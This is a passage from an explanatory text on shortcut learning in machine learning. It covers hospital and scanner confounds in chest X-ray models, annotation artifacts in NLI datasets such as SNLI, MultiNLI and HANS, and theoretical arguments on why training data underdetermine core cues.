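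Waterbirds provides clearer evidence that models rely on the spurious cue, because the experimenters chose the backgrounds. In CelebA, blond men may differ from blond women in ways other than gender, such as the shade of their hair or the lighting. However, the 41.1% accuracy on blond men is worse than guessing, which suggests that the model uses gender as a cue.

### Recognising the hospital

In medical images, the context can include the hospital where the image was taken. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Some of this difference came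 from labelling, because the Mount Sinai labels counted cases where the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

AUC measures performance as the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. On images from either training hospital alone, it did no better than in Indiana, with an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

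The combined figure is higher because in about three quarters of the possible pairs, the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the negative case is from the NIH. Knowing the hospital is enough to rank such a pair correctly. A rule that scored every patient by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the X-ray, had an AUC of 0.861.

A separate network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, and its style differs between hospitals. Masking the tokens would probably not have solved the problem, because most regions of an NIH image were enough alone to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Networks could also distinguish images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and its emergency department without error. The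 two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one set of images was stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only after inspecting images by hand.

Although a network can detect the hospital, a pneumonia model may not use that information. To test this, Zech and colleagues made five training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

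| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on both hospitals combined | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on the combined test. This finding is solid, but the decline in Indiana is less certain because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals are wide (0.552 to 0.730 in the first row, 0.645 to 0.819 in the balanced row).

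### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, many groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites and more than 112,000 negative ones from the NIH. Their networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse when tested on the first collection, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

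The researchers tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had the same gap. It also persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so the gap wasn't due to infected patients whose lungs looked normal.

They then swapped the left-or-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This divided the network's odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the positive image and multiplied them by about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The demonstration used only one pair of images, so it shows that the markers can affect the network's output, but not how often they determine it.

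DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. Half of that performance disappeared on external images, and they argue that part of the rest may also have come from shortcuts. Networks could also detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If these correlate with COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, testing on external images won't reveal that a model uses them. The conclusion that disease signs accounted for only a minority is an inference, because DeGrave and colleagues did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from such cues.

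Later work looked for shortcuts in the data before anyone trained a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each respond to one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If a classifier can separate positive from negative cases, the dataset contains that shortcut. The classifiers detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset from computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

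### When context is evidence

Using context is often correct. Xiao and colleagues point out that people use backgrounds too, and may need them when an object is blurred. If an object's appearance doesn't depend on its surroundings once the class is known, probability theory prescribes how to combine the two:

P(class | object, context) ∝ P(object | class) · P(class | context)

Suppose bobcats are nine times as common as domestic cats at one camera site, and a blurred picture fits a cat twice as well as it fits a bobcat. The odds are 9 to 2 in favour of a bobcat, and a biologist who knew the site would also choose bobcat. If a sharp picture fits a cat a thousand times better, the odds are 1,000 to 9 in favour of a cat, so the site hardly affects the answer.

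Relying on context causes errors when the context changes. At a new site where the two animals are equally common, the blurred picture is more likely to show a cat. A network that still applies the 9-to-1 ratio because the vegetation looks similar will answer "bobcat". A network can also weight context so heavily that the background overrides a clear view of the object.

Relying only on context is also an error when the task is to examine the object. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network could learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. This rule might work at every hospital, since doctors everywhere use chest tubes, but it would miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. Testing at another hospital would not reveal the problem unless the test included enough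 untreated patients.

Hospital pneumonia rates are a less obvious case. A model that assigns higher probabilities at Mount Sinai than at the NIH is using true information about those hospitals. But a doctor at Mount Sinai already knows where the patient is and needs a ranking of patients within that hospital. The relevant AUC for that ranking is 0.805, not 0.931.

Experiments can distinguish these uses of context by changing one part of the image at a time. When an image has no object, guessing from the background is the best a network can do, so accuracy on backgrounds alone isn't evidence of an error. To measure how well a model uses the object, researchers can vary the object and keep the context fixed, as in a test within one hospital. Varying the context around the same clearly visible object measures how much weight the model gives to context. Xiao and colleagues think that networks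 rely on backgrounds more than people do, but they infer this from people's ability to recognise most of the objects in ImageNet and did not test people on the pasted images.

### Editing X-rays to test a model

Swapping the background is harder in an X-ray than in a photograph, because the context includes the rest of the patient's body. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a chosen abnormality to a real, normal X-ray while leaving the rest of the anatomy largely unchanged. Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For the six abnormalities in the main experiment, the requested one was visible in 89% to 99% of cases.

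Cooke and colleagues ran four existing chest X-ray models on the images before and after editing. In all four, adding one abnormality also changed the predictions for others. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted probability of a hernia. Ark+, a large general-purpose model, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models seem to have learned, in part, that a patient with one abnormality is likely to have others.

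But some of these changes may be correct. The editor often added an unrequested enlarged heart. This happened in 35% to 50% of images for most abnormalities and in 92% of those with added lung fluid. A model that then reported an enlarged heart was correct about the image. Fluid in the lungs often results from heart disease, so a careful doctor would also consider one more likely after seeing the other. The effect on hernias is better evidence of a shortcut, although the editor may also make changes too subtle for a radiologist to see.

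Adding edited images to the training data reduced the unwanted changes. It raised AUC by 3% to 19% on two X-ray collections, one of which supplied the real training images, and by 1% to 11% for five of six abnormalities in external tests. Models trained on much larger collections still did better on external data. Because each edited image had only one added abnormality, the retrained model also developed a new bias toward underestimating the probability of a second abnormality when the first was present.

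## Annotation artifacts in language inference datasets

Whereas the spurious cues in the X-ray collections came from scanners and hospital routines, those in language datasets often come from the habits of the people who wrote the sentences. The best-documented case is natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging how a hypothesis relates to a premise.

### How crowd workers wrote the sentences

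*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). About 2,500 people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, helped build it. Each worker read the caption of a photograph, without seeing the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. The original caption became the premise, and the new ones became hypotheses labelled entailment, neutral and contradiction, in that order. The corpus contains 570,152 sentence pairs, about a hundred times as many as any earlier dataset of its kind.

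Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built MultiNLI with nearly the same method as SNLI. SNLI's premises were photo captions, which are short and describe only visible scenes, so MultiNLI took its premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone calls and government documents. The hypotheses were written by 387 workers, and the training set has 392,702 pairs.

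In both datasets, the worker knew the label before writing the sentence. A worker who needs a false caption for a picture of a cyclist can write that the cyclist is asleep, then reuse the idea for a picture of a man cooking. The task didn't reward subtler contradictions. A few SNLI workers submitted the same sentence for many captions, and Bowman and colleagues had to tell them not to.

The labels are mostly right. When other workers relabelled about a tenth of SNLI, the majority label matched the original author's for 91.2% of the pairs. The artifacts therefore come from sentences of a given kind tending to share a label, rather than from labelling errors.

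### Predicting the label without the premise

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses without their premises. The classifier used counts of words and pairs of adjacent words. Its accuracy on SNLI was 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, its accuracy was 53.9% for genres in the training set and 52.3% for new genres, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

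Nobody can do the intended task from the hypothesis alone, because "the man is sleeping" follows from some premises and contradicts others. The classifier's rule is a shortcut because it works on i.i.d. test data but must fail whenever the same hypothesis appears with a premise that changes the answer.

One SNLI premise describes a woman who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For entailment, the worker dropped details and wrote that there were "at least three people" on the dock. For neutral, the worker added a purpose, "to help provide for her family". For contradiction, the worker used "not". These habits recur throughout the dataset. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, calculated how often a hypothesis containing a given word has a particular label:

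| Label | Words in SNLI | Words in MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors (79%), instrument (74%), animal (69%) | Several (55%), various (54%) |
| Neutral | vacation (91%), winning (90%), favorite (89%) | addition (70%), also (69%) |
| Contradiction | Nobody (99.7%), No (96%), cats (93%) | None (85%), never (79%) |

The word "cat" in a hypothesis signals contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. But Gururangan and colleagues found that even the five words that best indicate contradiction in SNLI each occur in at most 3.2% of the contradictions, so the classifier's accuracy comes from many cues that each appear in few examples. Length also helps predict the label. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens, counting both words and punctuation marks, are neutral, since workers added details to make them, and about half of those with five or fewer are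 entailments. Deleting the examples that give away their label can create new cues. Without the contradictions that contain "no", for example, the word would become a sign of the other two labels.

Some of the crowd workers' habits may come from their instructions. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the SNLI guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true caption. Their example of a caption that might be true had puppies running "to catch a stick", and their false example had the pets sitting on a couch. In the dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" are two of the strongest signs of entailment, and purpose clauses are a sign of neutral. Gururangan and colleagues think the guidelines' examples primed the workers. This is plausible but unproven, because they did not collect hypotheses using different examples, and people describing photographs would often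 write "outdoors" anyway.

Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three language models from 2023 almost the same instructions as the human writers. They trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It scored 72% on the human-written hypotheses and between 86% and 96% on the machine-written ones. GPT-4 used "outdoors" 8,182 times, 97% of them in entailments, and wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. In Llama 2's hypotheses, "catch" indicated the neutral label, as in the guidelines' example. The artifacts therefore arise even without hurried or underpaid human writers, and asking for a sentence to fit a given label seems to be enough to produce them.

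#### Ten datasets

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a neural network on ten datasets, giving it only the hypotheses. On six of the datasets, the network was more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Accuracy without the premise | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
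| SNLI | crowd workers | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | crowd workers | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | software, from another dataset | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | science questions and answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | software | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | software, from another dataset | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| ADD-1 | edited premises | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | edited premises | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR | software, from another dataset | 50.0% | 50.0% |
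| MPE | simplified captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |

The gain over always guessing the most common label was largest for the two datasets in which people were asked to write hypotheses. The other gains have different causes. In FN+, software replaced a word in sentences, often making them ungrammatical, and the ungrammatical sentences are more often non-entailments. SPR tests whether a participant in an event had some property, such as being sentient. The network could classify "Experts were sentient" as true and "The campaign was sentient" as false from general knowledge of experts and campaigns. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different kind of bias because the regularity holds in the real world, not just in the dataset.

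A dataset can contain artifacts even if a model scores no better on it than it would by always guessing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work by Lai and Hockenmaier, who found that negation and word overlap strongly predict the labels in SICK. Yet Poliak's network did no better than that baseline on SICK. It could not have measured word overlap because it saw only one sentence of each pair, and it apparently failed to exploit the negation.

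The check is even weaker if nobody trains the classifier. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports scores of 21% to 29% without the premise, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and takes this as evidence that it is robust against simple artifacts. The scores come from two general-purpose language models, apparently not trained on the dataset's hypotheses. Models without that training cannot have learned patterns specific to the dataset, so their low scores are weak evidence that a trained model would find none.

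### Whether models use the artifacts

Even if a dataset can be solved using artifacts, a given model may not solve it that way. A classifier trained without premises has to use whatever clues to the label the hypotheses contain, but a model trained on both sentences may learn something else.

Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into easy examples, which their premise-free classifier got right, and hard examples, which it got wrong. DIIN, a leading model at the time that read both the premise and the hypothesis, scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts.

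The gap is weaker evidence that models rely on artifacts than it looks. A model that gave the same answers as the premise-free classifier would score zero on the hard examples, because they are the ones that classifier got wrong. DIIN scored 72.7% on them, so it must have drawn substantially on the premises. The hard examples may also be harder for other reasons, since workers who avoided the obvious give-away words perhaps wrote subtler sentences.

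Liu and colleagues built a stricter test set, in which every telltale phrase in the hypothesis points to a wrong label. For example, one hypothesis mentions a gentleman with "no chest hair", where "no" suggests contradiction although the premise entails the hypothesis. The accuracy of InferSent, an older network without BERT-style pretraining, fell from 97.2% on easy SNLI examples to 58.9% on the stricter set. That of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, fell from 98.9% to 75.8%. The drop was smaller for pretrained models but still large.

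A more direct test changes the premise and leaves the hypothesis alone, so a model that relies only on the hypothesis will keep its old answer. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) did this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took 300 SNLI examples that a premise-free model or a simple word-counting model had classified correctly, and rewrote each premise so that the right answer changed. For example, one hypothesis has a little girl riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she is walking the ox through a green field, and in the edited one she is sitting on it in the Sahara, so the correct label changes from contradiction to entailment.

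RoBERTa gave the correct new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes. The word-counting model did so in 16% of cases overall. But RoBERTa scored only 42% on changes from neutral to entailment. It often failed to accept a hypothesis even after the premise had been edited to support it, as one would expect if it still treated added detail as a sign of neutral. Each change had only 50 examples, so the exact figure is uncertain. "But they don't" in the title is too strong for this case, though the results refute the idea that RoBERTa ignored the premise altogether.

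Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea. They replaced each premise with a random one from the same dataset, which almost always makes "neutral" the right answer, and counted how often a model changed its earlier answer of entailment or contradiction. Across ten datasets and four tasks, they found that reliance on part of the input depended mainly on the dataset. The test is easy to run but lenient, because a random premise usually shares few words with the hypothesis and a model can pass by detecting the lack of overlap. Comparing words this way can itself be a shortcut, and a test that hides the premise can't detect it.

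### Three heuristics that use both sentences

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for shortcuts of this sort. They proposed three heuristics, all of which lead a model to answer "entailment":

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
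- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete phrase or clause within it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

The heuristics are nested. A constituent is always a subsequence, and a subsequence always consists of words from the premise.

Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), is generated from templates. For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates for which it gives the right answer and five for which it gives the wrong one, and produced 1,000 examples from each, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd. Where an example depended on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each relevant construction. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%.

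They trained four models on MultiNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN combines them according to a grammatical tree given as input. The fourth, BERT, was the state of the art at the time. The last three columns show accuracy on the examples where each heuristic gives the wrong answer.

| Model | MultiNLI test | Heuristics give the right answer | Overlap misleads | Subsequence misleads | Constituent misleads |
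|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

A model that guessed at random on these sentences would score around 50%. Scores near zero mean that the models answered "entailment" almost every time, as they would if they relied on the heuristics. BERT scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". It did better on some other constructions, such as clauses after "if" or "unless", which it correctly labelled as not entailed about half the time.

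The examples that mislead the models were no harder for people than the rest. Crowd workers scored 75% when the right answer was entailment and 77% when it was not, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd figures exclude the 105 of 200 participants who failed simple control questions, so they describe only attentive readers.

The errors models make on HANS match a specific cue, so HANS supports the claim about models as well as the claim about datasets. It also shows that a model can use the premise, as RoBERTa did in Srikanth and Rudinger's test, without using it correctly.

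### Architecture or training data

McCoy and colleagues asked whether the architectures or the training data were to blame. They counted the MultiNLI training examples to which each heuristic applies:

| Heuristic | Examples that support it | Examples that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 |

The overlap heuristic is right in 89% of the cases where it applies. Getting all 261 exceptions right would raise accuracy on the training set by less than 0.07 percentage points, so correcting the heuristic would do very little to reduce empirical risk. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". These are not clear evidence against the heuristic, because a model can handle them with another shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only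 the premise contains a negation.

Architecture seems to matter too. SPINN did better than DA and ESIM on the subsequence and constituent examples after training on the same data, and McCoy and colleagues infer that MultiNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics and that a tree-based model can use it. But the advantage is small, and SPINN's 11% is still far below chance. SPINN was also less accurate when the right answer was entailment, so part of the gain may reflect a stronger tendency to answer "non-entailment".

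BERT's failure is harder to attribute to its architecture. Earlier tests had found that BERT is good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires at least some ability to tell a subject from an object. Its 0% accuracy on examples with swapped subjects and objects suggests that it did not learn from MultiNLI how this distinction affects entailment. BERT was also trained on far more text than the other three models, so its better scores on the overlap examples may come from pretraining rather than architecture.

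Chance can also lead models with the same architecture and training data to learn different rules. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) describes 100 copies of BERT trained on MultiNLI, which differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of the final layer. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies were almost equally accurate on MultiNLI but varied widely on HANS. On the overlap examples, some did relatively well and used syntax, while others failed badly and behaved as if word order did not matter. A single BERT's scores on HANS should therefore not be taken to represent all of them.

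#### Adding examples that break the heuristics

McCoy and colleagues tested the role of the training data by adding 30,000 new sentence pairs to MultiNLI, about 8% of its size. They built the pairs from the HANS templates but included none of the actual test examples. After retraining, BERT and ESIM scored between 99% and 100% on every part of HANS, and SPINN scored at least 90%, so the main obstacle for these three models had been what MultiNLI contained. DA reached only 26% on the examples where word overlap is misleading. Its architecture was the limit because it ignores word order, so DA can't distinguish "The doctor paid the actor" from "The actor paid the doctor". BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%.

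To check whether the models had simply memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added data and tested on those. BERT scored 100% on swapped subjects and objects without having seen that template, so it had learned something more general. But the added data made BERT worse on some passive sentences. "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", and the original BERT always got such pairs right. When the added data contained only passives with the answer "non-entailment", BERT's accuracy on the entailed ones fell to 0%, probably because it had learned a new shortcut that a passive premise means non-entailment.

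They also tested BERT on sentences from another dataset, in which the hypothesis reverses a comparison, such as which of two animals is nastier. None of the HANS templates involves comparisons. On the short sentences where word overlap suggests the wrong answer, the added training data raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73%. On the long ones, accuracy rose only from 26% to 33%, perhaps because most of the HANS sentences are short.

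## Whether learning from correlations makes shortcuts unavoidable

BERT stopped relying on word overlap once McCoy and colleagues added training examples in which overlap gave the wrong answer. MultiNLI itself had too few such examples for the right rule to fit the data clearly better than the wrong one. Some researchers think any learning from correlations may lead to shortcuts, whatever the network or task, because training data show which cues occur with a label but not which cues are part of its meaning.

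### From one distribution to a shortcut

The argument has two premises. First, empirical risk minimization (ERM) favours any cue that helps predict the label, whether it is core or spurious. Second, a training distribution shows how well each cue predicts the label there, but not how well it will predict the label elsewhere. So developers cannot rely on a learner to find the intended rule if it uses only that distribution.

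To see the first premise at work, suppose that cows and camels are equally common in a set of photographs. The animal's shape indicates the right label in 90% of them, because some animals are distant or blurred, and the background indicates it in 95%. The two cues are independent given the label, so a blurred cow is as likely to stand on grass as a sharp one. The best predictor then gives each cue a weight equal to its log-odds:

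- shape: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20
- background: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

The classifier adds the weights of the cues that indicate "cow" and subtracts the weights of those that indicate "camel". It answers "cow" if the result is positive and "camel" if it is negative. In the 14% of photographs where the cues disagree, the background always outweighs the shape. Following the background is the right choice in training, since it is correct in 68% of those cases.

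So the best possible predictor always predicts the label associated with the background. It scores 95% on data like the training data and 50% where backgrounds are random. A rule based on shape alone would score 90% on both, but its training error is twice as high, so ERM selects against it.

Unlimited data from the same source would not change the result, because the estimated weights would converge to 2.20 and 2.94. If anything, a small sample is more likely to lead the learner to the intended rule by chance. The probability that shape is right more often than the background is about 7% in a sample of 100 photographs and practically zero in a sample of 10,000.

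For the second premise, one might hope that some subtler pattern in the data reveals which cue is core. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that it need not. They describe data with two cues, one that agrees with the label 75% of the time and one that agrees 85% of the time, and give two processes that could have produced them:

- The first cue determines the label, apart from 25% noise. The second cue merely accompanies the label, 80% of the time in one setting and 90% in another.
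- The second cue determines the label, apart from 15% noise. The first cue merely accompanies the label, 80% of the time in one setting and 70% in another.

If half of the examples come from each setting, both processes yield the same distribution. But in a new setting, the first cue stays reliable under one process and the second cue under the other. Lin and colleagues show that such an alternative process exists for any distribution of this general kind.

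They then built both cases from coloured handwritten digits. In one dataset, the label depended on the digit's shape, while colour was spurious. In the other, the roles were reversed. The spurious cue agreed with the label in only 10% of the test images.

| Training method | Test accuracy when shape is the core cue | Test accuracy when colour is the core cue |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
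| EIIL, which guesses the setting of each example | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization, with the settings given | 66.4% | 84.7% |

ERM relied mainly on colour in both datasets, which was nearly right in one and badly wrong in the other. EIIL, a method for avoiding spurious cues, favoured shape and so failed on the dataset where relying on colour worked. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) proves a similar result for graph data, and reports that two methods that guess the settings did worse there than ERM.

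These proofs are compatible with a learner avoiding shortcuts if its inductive bias happens to suit the task. For example, a convolutional network avoids the location rule for stars and moons because it cannot represent that rule. But every learner has to depend on something other than the data. Geirhos and colleagues write that data "cannot replace making assumptions", and Ye and colleagues relate this to the "no free lunch" theorem that no single model is best for every problem.

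### More data from the same source

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that the quirks of individual sentences don't average out as a language dataset grows. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single word gives any information about the label on its own. "Amazing" mostly appears in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can follow a "not" or be sarcastic, and judges it in context.

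Their model of a biased writer is simple. The writer thinks of examples in which a given word is equally common with both labels, but whenever the word comes with label 0, the writer discards the example with probability r. All the label-1 examples containing the word survive, along with a fraction 1 − r of the label-0 examples, so

P(label 1 | word) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0 this is 50%, and with r = 1 it is 100%. A writer who discards one such example in 13 brings it to 52%. The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula, so collecting more examples in the same way leaves the bias where it was. (Gardner and colleagues do not claim that people really write like this, only that the outcome resembles what human habits produce.)

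To detect the bias, they compute

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here p̂ is the observed share of one label among the examples that contain the word, p₀ is the share expected without bias, and n is the number of those examples. If a word goes with one of two labels 52% of the time, z is 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4 at 100 examples and 0.02 / 0.005 = 4 at 10,000. A z of 0.4 could easily arise by chance, but a z of 4 almost certainly did not. Testing thousands of words at once requires a stricter threshold, about 5 for the 28,000 words of the SNLI corpus.

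Many words in SNLI correlate with a label more strongly than chance can explain. Some are conspicuous, such as "nobody", but others are everyday words. "For" and "to" correlate with the neutral label, and "there" and "near" correlate with entailment. The correlations of these everyday words are slight, but they are statistically significant because the words are so frequent.

Gardner and colleagues' conclusion that larger datasets are more likely to contain artifacts is easy to misread as a claim that biases grow with dataset size. The word in the example has a 52% bias at both sizes, and the larger dataset only provides stronger evidence of it. A 52% bias is a weak cue, with a log-odds weight of 0.08. About 27 independent words with this bias, all indicating the same label, would together match one cue that is right 90% of the time. We therefore can't infer from a significant z whether a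 model will rely on the word.

To find out, the researchers gave trained models a single word as either the premise or the hypothesis and left the other sentence empty. They compared the 50 words with the highest z for each label with the 50 lowest. For a model trained on SNLI, the high-z words raised the predicted probability of their label more than the low-z words did, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. For a model trained on RTE, a dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was 2.2 points.

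Gardner and colleagues attribute the gap between the two datasets to their size, but the datasets also differ in other ways, and the models had different architectures. They also acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, so the figures may not describe how the models treat the same words in real sentences.

Using more writers would help only if their habits differ. Gardner and colleagues argue that when a dataset combines many people's work, independent biases tend to cancel out, while shared ones remain. SNLI had about 2,500 writers, but they all read the same instructions.

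### Informative cues and unstable cues

Gardner and colleagues treat every correlation between a single word and the label as spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that a word can be informative without being unreliable. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with favourable reviews if the reviewers like pizza. Other reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine any using "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

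He shows with a toy grammar that ordinary language will almost never meet the standard of a competency problem. Suppose that one sentence in ten contains a negation, in favourable and unfavourable reviews alike. Then 90% of sentences containing "delicious" are favourable, even though no writer has been careless or biased. The word would be uninformative only if half of the sentences contained a negation. Even then, replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" would reverse the sentiment of a sentence, so a word can pass the statistical test and still help determine the label.

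Eisenstein worries about words that correlate with the label even though changing them would not change the label. People cannot identify these words from data alone; they also have to understand the task. The second premise of the underdetermination argument therefore applies to the people who check a dataset as well as to the learner.

In natural language inference, inserting "not" into a hypothesis often changes whether the premise entails it, so a good model must be sensitive to the word. But a model that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds "not" has learned a shortcut. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that cues of this mixed kind are more common in language tasks than purely irrelevant ones. A model that misuses such a cue gives it the wrong weight and neglects the context, and neither a balanced dataset nor complete insensitivity to the word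 is the right target.

The two sides disagree less than their definitions suggest. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system meant only to classify film reviews should use "amazing". They object to relying on the word when the task is meant to test whether a machine understands language. Eisenstein's criticism shows that the number of statistically significant words is a poor measure of how many shortcuts a dataset offers. It does not affect the point about dataset size, because more data from the same process will preserve the correlation with "pizza" just as it preserves the one with "amazing".

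### Data from more settings

Adding photographs from a second source can make shape a better predictor than background. In the cows and camels example, suppose that backgrounds in the new source are random while shape is as reliable as before. If one photograph in nine comes from the new source, the background is right in 8/9 × 95% + 1/9 × 50% = 90% of the combined data, the same as shape. With any larger share, the best predictor follows shape. A developer with 7,000 photographs from the old source would need only 1,000 from the new one, whereas another million from the old source would not help.

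This assumes that the learner cannot tell which source a photograph came from. If the new photographs were all black and white, the best predictor would use the background in colour photographs and the shape in black-and-white ones, so the shortcut would remain.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, analyse the value of extra settings in a linear model with normally distributed data. They measure the diversity of the settings by γ, which in the simplest case is the largest difference between any two settings in the average value of a spurious cue. If γ is zero, even unlimited data can fail to identify the core cues. Otherwise, in the case they work out most fully, the number of examples required from each setting is proportional to

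1 / (number of settings × γ²)

Doubling the difference between the settings therefore reduces the number of examples needed per setting as much as quadrupling the number of settings. The settings must also differ in every spurious cue. Photographs from ten countries would not reveal that the background is spurious if only the lighting varied.

Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which the data are enough to identify the core cue, but no fast algorithm can find it if an unproven assumption about computational hardness is true. They designed these worst cases for the proof, so they do not show that ordinary datasets are this difficult.

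#### A million robot episodes

A large dataset can still lack the right variety, as it did for some robot policies. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, which pools many smaller datasets into a collection of more than a million recorded episodes. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, three of these policies consistently tried to pick up a coke instead. The spoon task comes from one of the smaller datasets and the coke task occurs only in another, so the policies had apparently acted on the look of the scene and ignored the instruction.

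Xing and colleagues found that each smaller dataset has little variety and that the datasets overlap little with one another. The camera view therefore reveals which dataset an image comes from, and hence which tasks are likely. This happens even if view and task are independent within each dataset. For two equally large datasets with no overlap at all, they derive the strength of the link between view and task as

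4 / (C + 4)

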